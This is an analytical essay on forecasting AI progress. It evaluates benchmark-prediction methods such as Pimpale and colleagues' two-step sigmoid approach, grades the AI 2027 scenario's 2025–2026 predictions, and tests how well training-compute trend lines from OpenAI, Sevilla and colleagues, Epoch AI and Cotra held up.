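The two-step method first predicts a general score z with a straight line, then converts it into a benchmark score with a sigmoid:

1. z = cx + d
2. y = σ(ez + f)

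Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models because they wanted to predict the best model at a future date. They fitted the sigmoid to all models because they expected the relationship between general ability and benchmark score to be the same for frontier and other models, and including both gave them more data.

Suppose the best general score rises by 1 unit a year, and each unit adds 1.2 on the logistic scale. A benchmark at 63% would reach 85% in a year, and one at 36% would reach 65%. If the general score rises by 1.5 units instead, they would reach 91% and 77%. The same error in forecasting the general score therefore makes the forecast wrong by 6 points on the first benchmark and 12 on the second, because the logistic curve is steepest at 50%.

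Pimpale and colleagues tried two general scores. One was the first of the three principal components that Ruan and colleagues had used. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons.

Elo ratings have no ceiling and are easy to obtain, even for commercial models whose developers disclose little. The first principal component, by contrast, stops rising once models have saturated every benchmark in it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that it can lose information even earlier, because each saturated benchmark drops out of the comparison. But an Elo rating describes a model only relative to the others on the site, so Pimpale and colleagues read a forecast rating as a comparison with the models of early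 2025.

### Testing the six methods

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods, each using one of the two inputs to predict benchmark scores in one of three ways: directly, through Elo or through the principal component. They used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models. The leaderboard covered six benchmarks, including hard problems from MATH, graduate-level science questions and a harder version of MMLU.

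Their expanding window of four groups gave three tests per benchmark. They recalculated the principal component for each test, using only the data available up to that point and leaving out the benchmark they were predicting. Otherwise, the general score would have partly reflected the results they were trying to predict.

They first tested the second step alone, using each new model's actual general score to predict its benchmark results. The root-mean-square error over all models was 6.8 points for the principal component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Release date did worst here, probably because developers release weak models alongside strong ones, so a model's release date is weak evidence of how good it is.

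A forecast of the frontier needs only the best model at each date, and there release date did better. These are the errors for the complete methods on frontier models, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Input | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

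With release date as the input, adding the principal component cut the error by about a third. The ranking is less certain than errors given to three decimal places imply, because each group contained only nine or ten models, few of which were on the frontier. Pimpale and colleagues skipped any group with no frontier models, and they warn that the frontier errors are noisier than those for all models. Adding Elo improved the forecast from release date but made the forecast from compute much worse, which may be a sign of this noise. The lowest of the six errors is also probably due partly to luck.

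The table doesn't include a no-change baseline, so it doesn't show how much any method gained over assuming that the record would stand. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a later test on the same six benchmarks, with a simple baseline and far more models, numbering in the thousands. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed. They then fitted a sigmoid to these limits in one period and checked it in the next.

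If 95% of the new models fall below a limit meant for 98%, the coverage error is 3 percentage points. The sigmoid's average coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single limit that ignored compute. This supports using a sigmoid, but the test was easier than forecasting the frontier because Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that had appeared in the earlier period, so they didn't have to extrapolate to larger models.

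### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then predicted scores on three agent benchmarks. They used release date and Elo, the second-best method in the backtest, because companies no longer disclosed the training compute of most leading models and many of those models lacked a full set of benchmark scores.

The paper makes two kinds of forecast. The low-elicitation forecasts use results from 17 models tested on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with the same simple setup of two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecasts add the best results from public leaderboards. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54%, which can't be scored against the public results because those came from more elaborate setups.

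The high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench can be compared with the AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2025, a month before Pimpale and colleagues published. RE-Bench had only a low forecast. The outcomes are those AI Digest used to settle its survey.

| Benchmark | Two-step method | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
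| RE-Bench | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench together, the method had a root-mean-square error of 12.1 points, and the survey median had one of 15.0. A no-change forecast from the survey's starting scores, 55% and 35%, would have had an error of 37.9, or 33.9 with the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 on SWE-bench Verified. Two benchmarks are too few to show that the formula beats the crowd, but it did at least as well without anyone's judgement of the individual tasks. (Pimpale and colleagues also give the SWE-bench forecast as 85% in their introduction, which would reduce that miss from about 6 points to 4.)

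The Cybench result weakens Epoch AI's view that survey respondents forecast too low partly because they did not extrapolate from earlier scores. The formula only extrapolated, and its forecast was still 16 points too low, compared with 20 for the survey. Following the same trend would have removed only a fifth of the respondents' error.

The formula did much worse on RE-Bench. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, so its forecast implied a rise of 0.12 in a year when the record rose by 0.52. The comparison is unfair to the method, because the survey asked for the best score anyone would get, while Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores under low elicitation. They did so because they had only METR's scores for eight models and no public RE-Bench results from elaborate setups. A correct low-elicitation forecast could have been well below the record.

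Pimpale and colleagues also left out growth in the computation that models use while answering, and warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result. With reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, a company could raise a score by increasing this computation, without more training compute or a better setup. Some survey respondents took this into account. According to Epoch AI, respondents who predicted 1.2 or more on RE-Bench tended to think that its tasks suited reasoning models and gave quick feedback.

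Some respondents predicted an average RE-Bench score above 1.82, although Epoch AI calculated that this was the highest achievable average across the seven tasks. The formula couldn't produce such a forecast because it had a ceiling of 1.67.

### Why the backtest was not enough

The backtest error for release date through Elo was 9.5 points. The errors of 6 and 16 points on two benchmarks are not far from that, and with so few results, chance could explain the difference. The RE-Bench forecast was off by 0.40, about a quarter of the scale up to its ceiling, but the difference in elicitation makes that error hard to interpret. The backtest was a poor guide to the size of the later errors for several reasons.

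The most obvious difference is the length of the forecasts. Some of the backtest's windows covered only two months, while the forecasts for January 2026 looked ahead almost a year. A straight-line forecast is unlikely to go far wrong in two months. In the backtest, the error rose only from 8.0 to 9.5 points when the Elo rating had to be predicted as well as the benchmark score, although the first figure covers all models and the second only frontier models. An error in the line's slope has several times as long to build up over a year as over two months.

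Pimpale and colleagues also backtested on a different kind of benchmark from the ones they forecast. The backtest used a leaderboard that gave every model the same questions under consistent conditions, while the forecasts were for agent benchmarks, where results depend heavily on the software around the model. Their high-elicitation data combined results from their own simple setup with public results, nearly all of which used different setups. If newer models had better setups, part of the rise in scores came from the software but was counted in the fitted curve as a gain in the models' general ability.

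At least part of the error must come from the second step. The first step used the same line between release date and Elo for both benchmarks, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and the one for Cybench was too low. A steeper line would have improved the Cybench forecast but made the SWE-bench forecast worse. Models may have improved at cybersecurity faster than at fixing software bugs, or the setups may have contributed to the error.

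Averaging the backtest over six benchmarks can hide such differences. When Zhang and colleagues looked at the benchmarks separately, the coverage error stayed within 2 points on four of them. The main exception was the hard MATH problems, where newer models kept exceeding the limits fitted to earlier ones. They estimate that the score models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could reach rose from 3% to 94% over the period of the data. Better training methods produced this progress, so a formula based on size or compute alone would have missed nearly all of it.

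Release date is a better predictor here because it reflects both better methods and more compute, but only if their combined rate of progress stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested what happens when that rate changes by fitting a straight line to the general scores of record-setting models. It chose a deliberately pessimistic cut-off of October 2024, just as reasoning models appeared. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, and the trend seems to have become faster, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier scores.

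Pimpale and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the dates when models would reach certain scores. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, repeated the forecast on each and looked at the spread of the results, a method known as bootstrapping. The spread shows how much the forecast depends on which models happen to be in the dataset. It can't account for a new kind of model that is absent from the dataset.

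### Later versions of the method

Later researchers have made the most progress on the second step, predicting one benchmark score from other results. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and sought to fill in the missing ones. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score.

BenchPress gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two matching weights, then combines them to predict a score on the logistic scale. It finds these values by alternately adjusting the models' numbers and the benchmarks' weights until the predictions fit the known scores. Two numbers per model worked best, and they explained over 90% of the variation on the combinations of models and benchmarks with complete data.

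Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 newly released models. For each model, they used only data from before its release plus five of its own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. This can't be compared directly with the errors of Pimpale and colleagues, because a median ignores how large the worst errors are. But it is small, given that repeated runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points and a different harness can change it by more than 5.

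Not every pair of benchmarks is so closely related. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a straight line between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using 34 models up to March 2026:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

The typical error was 8.2 points, and the 95% prediction interval was 16.2 points either way. A model with 80% on SWE-bench Verified should therefore score about 87% on GPQA, with an interval from 71% to 104%, although scores cannot exceed 100%. Five models from April that were not used in the fit gave a first check on later data. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was about 3 points from the line, well inside the interval.

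Both methods need scores from the model they are predicting, as Ruan and colleagues' method did. They can save a company from running dozens of benchmarks on a new model, but they can't predict what next year's best model will score. That prediction still depends on the first step, and researchers disagree about which curve to use for it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) replaces a single steady trend with two sigmoids, one for the gains from ordinary training and one for the gains from reasoning. It forecasts that capabilities will soon level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

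The two-sigmoid curve fits past results better than the exponential trend the paper disputes, but that fit was measured on the same data used to choose the curve. The paper held out no models for testing because so few were available. The curve also has more adjustable parameters, which usually improve this kind of fit whether or not they improve the forecast, and the paper concedes that the comparison isn't rigorous. The plateau forecast has therefore been tested less than the two-step method had been before its forecasts for 2026.

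## The AI 2027 scenario measured against events

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story that follows AI from mid-2025 to superintelligence in 2027. It gives dated figures for benchmarks, company finances and computing power, whereas formulas like those above predict one score at a time. Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021 but stopped it at 2026. The group published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, so people can now check its first year and a half.

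### What the scenario predicted

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025, AI companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. OpenBrain builds huge data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, this AI makes its research about 1.5 times as fast. Later that year, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects to catch up. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

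The table gives some of the figures, with OpenAI standing in for OpenBrain on revenue and valuation.

| Quantity | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025 | 62% in late September, on a revised version |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
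| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Leading company's revenue and valuation | $55 billion and $2.5 trillion in 2026 | Not yet due |

### The pace multiplier

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a multiplier for the pace of progress, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

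AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%. The best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a rise of 2.5 points. Progress was therefore 2.5 / 13, or about 0.19 of the predicted rise. Comparing 74.5% directly with 85% would make the forecast look much better, because it would count the 72% that models had already reached.

This grade depends heavily on the starting score and end date. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent grading, pointed out that the highest score on the benchmark's own website was 65.4% when the scenario came out. From there, models gained 9.1 of the 19.6 points needed, or 0.46. Grading at the end of 2025 also raises the grade. By then the record was 80.9%, so it had risen by about 1 point a month since April, compared with a predicted 2.6, or about 0.4 of the predicted pace. Respondents to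 the AI Digest survey overestimated this benchmark too, so people who expected superintelligence in 2027 weren't the only ones to make this mistake.

The speed-up of AI software research received a grade of only 17%, for a different reason. The group wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and later decided that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the grade compares a revised estimate for early 2026 with the unrevised estimate for April 2025.

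Suppose the forecasters thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast and would soon make it 1.4 times as fast, but the speedup actually rose from 1.0 to 1.22. The true gain of 0.22 is slightly larger than the predicted 0.2. Measured from the mistaken starting value, though, the gain is only 0.02, a tenth of the prediction. AI Futures Project says the scenario's grade on this item is arguably too harsh. The low grade reflects a real error, but one mostly about where AI stood in 2025 and less about how fast it was improving.

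### How the average changes the verdict

AI Futures Project's main estimate in February was that events were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged the pace of progress on the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

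The difference comes largely from compute, which accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have to average 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The group is most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, so it prefers the category average. That is a sensible reason, but the median is more useful for judging how many of the numbers were roughly right, because it implies that at least eight of the 15 were at 84% of the predicted pace or better.

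A category average can also hide opposite results. Revenue and valuation together averaged 80%, although revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025 and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The choice matters because the group uses the pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the rapid advance to superintelligence begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the advance begins in late 2027. At 58% it would begin around April 2028, and at 84% around May 2027. The same set of grades can therefore give dates almost a year apart, depending on which pace is used. AI Futures Project then moved its own estimate later, to mid-2028, because it expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

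### Two curves for the time horizon

The group compares growth in the time horizon at 80% success, as measured by METR, with two curves. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally displayed, which contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve among those from the group's April 2025 model in which AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027.

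The score of 1.04 is the better measure of the model, because a mistake in a graph doesn't make the reasoning behind it wrong. But in a forward test only the published curve counts, and its score is 0.66. The group reports both scores and says its newer model would have given a result between them.

The curve also gets steeper, so being on pace early in 2026 doesn't mean it will hold. It reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The record in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, so getting there by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months. A curve for the same scenario from the newer model reaches about a year. METR's current tasks are too short to measure either value.

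### Other people's gradings

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the scenario more favorably in October. It concluded that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, so the scenario was late by "weeks, not months". It used a SWE-bench Verified score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three points below the prediction.

A reader objected that this score came from running many attempts in parallel and using an internal scoring program to choose among them. The post's author replied that benchmarks measure capability rather than cost, and that no amount of money could have bought such a score a year earlier. Both positions are defensible, but a grader has to use the same kind of score at the start and the end. When the reader compared only scores with parallel attempts, they had risen by about 2 points a month against a predicted 3, or about 0.67 of the predicted pace,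 compared with 0.19 for single attempts.

OSWorld raised a similar problem, because the scenario predicted a score on the original benchmark and the 62% came from its successor, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the successor, but OpenAI's Operator agent fell from 38% to 31%, so adding a fixed number of points would not convert scores from one version to the other. On 3 October, a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on the successor by making ten attempts at each task. A skilled person scores about the same.

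Even if the scores count, a one-month delay is large for a forecast made four months ahead, as the post's author accepted in the comments. "A month late" sounds much better than "20% slower", but both describe the same result. Taking five months instead of four means moving at 0.8 times the forecast pace, and events forecast for January 2027 would then happen around June.

AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but many of them are hard to get wrong. For example, the scenario describes agents that "struggle to get widespread usage" but gives no figure for how many users would count as widespread. The group calls its description of how companies train models to follow written principles an easy prediction, because it was already true when the scenario came out. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can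 grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

Some of the more specific claims were wrong. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimates that the leading American company is at most two months ahead. Another reader pointed out that the group didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the correction either.

### The revisions of 2026

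In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the group's estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Kokotajlo used 75% as his single figure.

Some of that increase may come from a change in what the group counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. This was reasonable, since a benchmark result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about progress in 2026. But removing a very low grade raises the average. For example, 0.19, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.63, and without the 0.19 the average is 0.85. The February and August figures cover different predictions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

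AI Futures Project's largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which it had tied to one survey that showed no increase. The group thinks AI has become more prominent anyway and wonders whether it chose a poor measure. It considers the chapter on early 2026, about automating coding, very close to what happened. It counts the chapter on mid-2026 as more of a miss, because the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects.

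The three forecasters agreed on the scenario's grade but disagreed about when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Kokotajlo's median estimate was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier because of the grade, so even he gave it little weight compared with his other methods.

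Their forecasts changed much more in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

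If that is right, the group's August model failed badly within three months. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, it had produced less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. All of the forecasters now think AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance before 2029.

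The new result concerns one quantity at one company, so it doesn't mean that the whole scenario is five months behind reality. Outsiders also can't check the estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence made public.

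Other company data suggest slower progress than the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the scenario with figures on how OpenAI's staff use AI at work. The length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark, while real work is messier. Both findings could be correct, since AI might speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. They would still support different conclusions about whether the scenario is on course, because they measure different things.

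### From early pace to a later date

As with the AI Digest survey, even a perfect grade for the scenario's 2025 predictions would be weak evidence about its later ones, because people who disagree about the later years can make similar predictions for 2025. One commenter on the October grading wrote that the 2025 predictions hadn't seemed radical and that even a committed sceptic would probably have made similar ones. Another agreed with most of the story up to the end of 2026 but didn't expect AI research to become nearly self-sufficient soon afterwards. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the economist Matthew Barnett, who expected the scenario to look roughly correct until around 2029 but didn't expect economic growth above 15% in any year up to then.

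The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecast from the start. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the group kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. A pace somewhat below 1 was therefore close to what he expected.

A scenario that assumes the most likely duration for every step can run too fast, because slow steps can add more time than quick ones can save. Suppose a forecast has four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. Using the most likely duration for each step gives a total of 24 months, but the chance that all four are that quick is only 13%, and the median total is 48 months. One of the scenario's authors replied to this argument that the group had combined likely steps with a check on the plausibility of the whole scenario,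 so the bias may be smaller than in this example.

Multiplying all the scenario's dates by one factor assumes that a delay stays proportional, but in the scenario AI speeds up AI research. Progress could overtake the schedule after a slow start if that speedup comes earlier than expected, or fall further behind if it comes later, since each delay could cause another. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the date. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures group does.

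### Hit-or-miss grading

The usual alternative to a pace multiplier is to check whether each prediction came true by its deadline. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. Each edition includes up to ten predictions for the following twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% with half credit for partials.

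The headline figure combines predictions about AI research with others about takeovers, chip companies and elections. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) labels each prediction by subject, which makes it possible to separate them:

| Subject | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Industry, investment and hardware | 11 | 3 | 9 | 54% |
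| Policy and geopolitics | 5 | 5 | 4 | 54% |
| Safety, biology, media and other | 7 | 2 | 5 | 57% |

The research predictions scored highest, but the report's own authors judge them, and changing one verdict would move the score by up to 6 points. One 2021 prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The authors counted it as correct, although the model they cited missed both conditions, scoring 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The research predictions also cover more than capability, including one that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model.

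The report marked that prediction as a miss after a year and says that events later overtook it. A multiplier would have given it partial credit for being roughly right but early, which hit-or-miss grading does not do. But a multiplier can also make a failed prediction sound nearly successful. Of the four 2025 figures in the AI 2027 table, only revenue met its target on time, so a hit-or-miss grader would record one hit and three misses.

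Neither method accounts for how hard the predictions were. *State of AI Report* says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. But at least four of its correct predictions were that little would change, for example that Nvidia's challengers would not take much of its market. Without a probability recorded in advance for each prediction, readers cannot tell whether a 57% score reflects skill at spotting unlikely events or many easy predictions.

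## Trend lines for training compute

The compute predictions in *AI 2027* were mostly on pace. Many other forecasts also depend on training compute, partly because people can count it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) points out that progress in algorithms and data, by contrast, is hard to track. In 2024, Epoch AI called compute its best predictor of broad AI capabilities.

A formula like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 converts a known amount of compute into a score. To forecast a score for a future date, a forecaster must first predict how much compute developers will use by then, and any error in that prediction carries over to the score. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of a benchmark score, and the correct amount of compute gives a score of 50%. A forecast that assumes ten times the correct amount gives 73%, and one that assumes 4,000 times the correct amount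 gives 97%.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute is off by a factor of 4,000 for GPT-4. OpenAI estimated the compute behind 15 well-known systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5 times a year (2^(12/3.4)), which OpenAI rounded to 10.

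The trend can be extended to GPT-4 in three steps:

1. AlexNet used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much, or 1,740. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlphaGo Zero therefore used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations).
2. From October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out, to GPT-4's release in March 2023 is 65 months. That allows 19.1 doublings, which multiply compute by about 570,000.
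3. The result is about 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extended trend is roughly 4,000 times too high. It is still almost 2,000 times too high if growth is set at OpenAI's rounded figure of ten times a year.

OpenAI wrote that the trend could continue for several more years, that cost would eventually limit it, and that being confident of an early end would be a mistake, but it never predicted a figure for 2023. Its figures show why the trend couldn't have lasted until GPT-4. OpenAI believed the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. If the hardware cost $5 million, 570,000 times as much computing power would cost almost $3 trillion at the same prices. Even if prices had halved every two years, the hardware for a run of the same length would have cost over $400 billion. Less than two months after OpenAI's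 post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

Training compute stopped following OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied around ten doublings. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, the record for training compute doubled about every nine months.

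### A slower trend for the largest models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger set of 123 notable systems. For the years OpenAI had covered, they estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, so OpenAI's trend was about right for that period. But even a doubling time of 6.2 months, extended from AlphaGo Zero, gives about ten times GPT-4's compute.

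Sevilla and colleagues then split the models of 2010 to 2022 into two groups. Compute for most models doubled every 5.7 months. From late 2015, large companies also trained a few models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest, and compute for these doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. On this view, OpenAI found such a short doubling time because it fitted one line to both groups, so the jump from ordinary to very large models looked like rapid growth. Sevilla and colleagues favoured this explanation over a single trend that had slowed down, but they weren't confident in the split, which they first made by eye. They also warned that the slower growth of the very large models might be noise, since there were only 16 of them.

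In May 2024, Epoch AI analyzed training compute again with three times as much data and recommended a growth rate of four to five times a year. Both this trend and the 2022 ones can be tested on Grok 3 and Grok 4, two models from Elon Musk's company xAI. The 2022 forecasts below start from 8 × 10²³ FLOP, where the trend line for very large models ended early that year. The 2024 forecasts start from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. Amounts below are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

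| Trend | Grok 3 (February 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models: doubling every 9.9 months | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, other models: doubling every 5.7 months | 6.4 | 12 |
| Epoch AI: 4 times a year | 25 | 45 |
| Epoch AI: 5 times a year | 33 | 64 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used | 46 | about 50 |

The trend for very large models, the obvious choice for predicting the next record, gave a figure 46 times too low for Grok 3. The faster rate was still seven times too low. Epoch AI's range was slightly too low for Grok 3 and contained Grok 4. Its trend was easier to get right because it had to hold for only 14 months for Grok 3 and 19 for Grok 4, compared with about three years for the 2022 trends. Epoch AI produced both the trend and the estimates used to judge it.

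GPT-4 allows a longer test, but only if the growth rate comes from older data. Starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, Epoch AI showed that growth of four to five times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, close to GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵. However, it had fitted that rate to data that included GPT-4, a form of leakage. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the largest ones. Those rates predict between 0.8 and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range that includes the actual figure but spans a factor of almost nine.

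AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero may explain part of the error in both earlier trends. They used far more compute than any other system in 2017, near the end of the period OpenAI studied and near the start of the period covered by the trend for very large models. Epoch AI found that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Its estimate of growth since 2018 is 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times a year without them.

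Epoch AI leaves some models out of its trend line because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That was a reasonable choice for predicting language models in 2024. It is less clearly reasonable now that companies also train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results.

### Cotra's 2020 report

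*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast to use compute as its input. Cotra asked when someone could first afford a training run large enough to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute required by comparison with biological quantities, then modelled how fast spending would rise, hardware would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

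Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough cost of $4.6 million for GPT-3, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at around $500 million. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). At that rate, starting from GPT-3's cost, the largest run would cost about $430 million by July 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

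In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander judges that events have confirmed most of the assumptions that Cotra's critics attacked, including her reliance on scaling. Yet he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible for transformative AI. Both judgements can be right, because a forecaster who predicts the growth of training runs well can still be decades off if they misjudge how much compute transformative AI needs.

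### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Up to GPT-4.5, each new GPT model used more training compute than the one before, and each whole-numbered generation used about 100 times more than the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

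Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort from pre-training to post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training is everything after that, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Most models used to get about 100 times more pre-training than post-training. The new reasoning methods then let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, an equally good model would cost $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

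OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and spare compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

As a result, the best model no longer reliably came from the largest run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total, but most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Anyone who assumed the best model would come from the largest run therefore overestimated its compute by a factor of about 19.

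That forecaster would also have underestimated what the compute could do, and the two errors can cancel. Take the earlier example, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 on the logistic scale, and suppose the old formula predicts a score of 50% for the best model, given the compute it really used. If reasoning methods raise the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, the model scores 73%. A forecaster who assumes 19 times too much compute and ignores the new methods predicts 78%, which is only 5 points too high.

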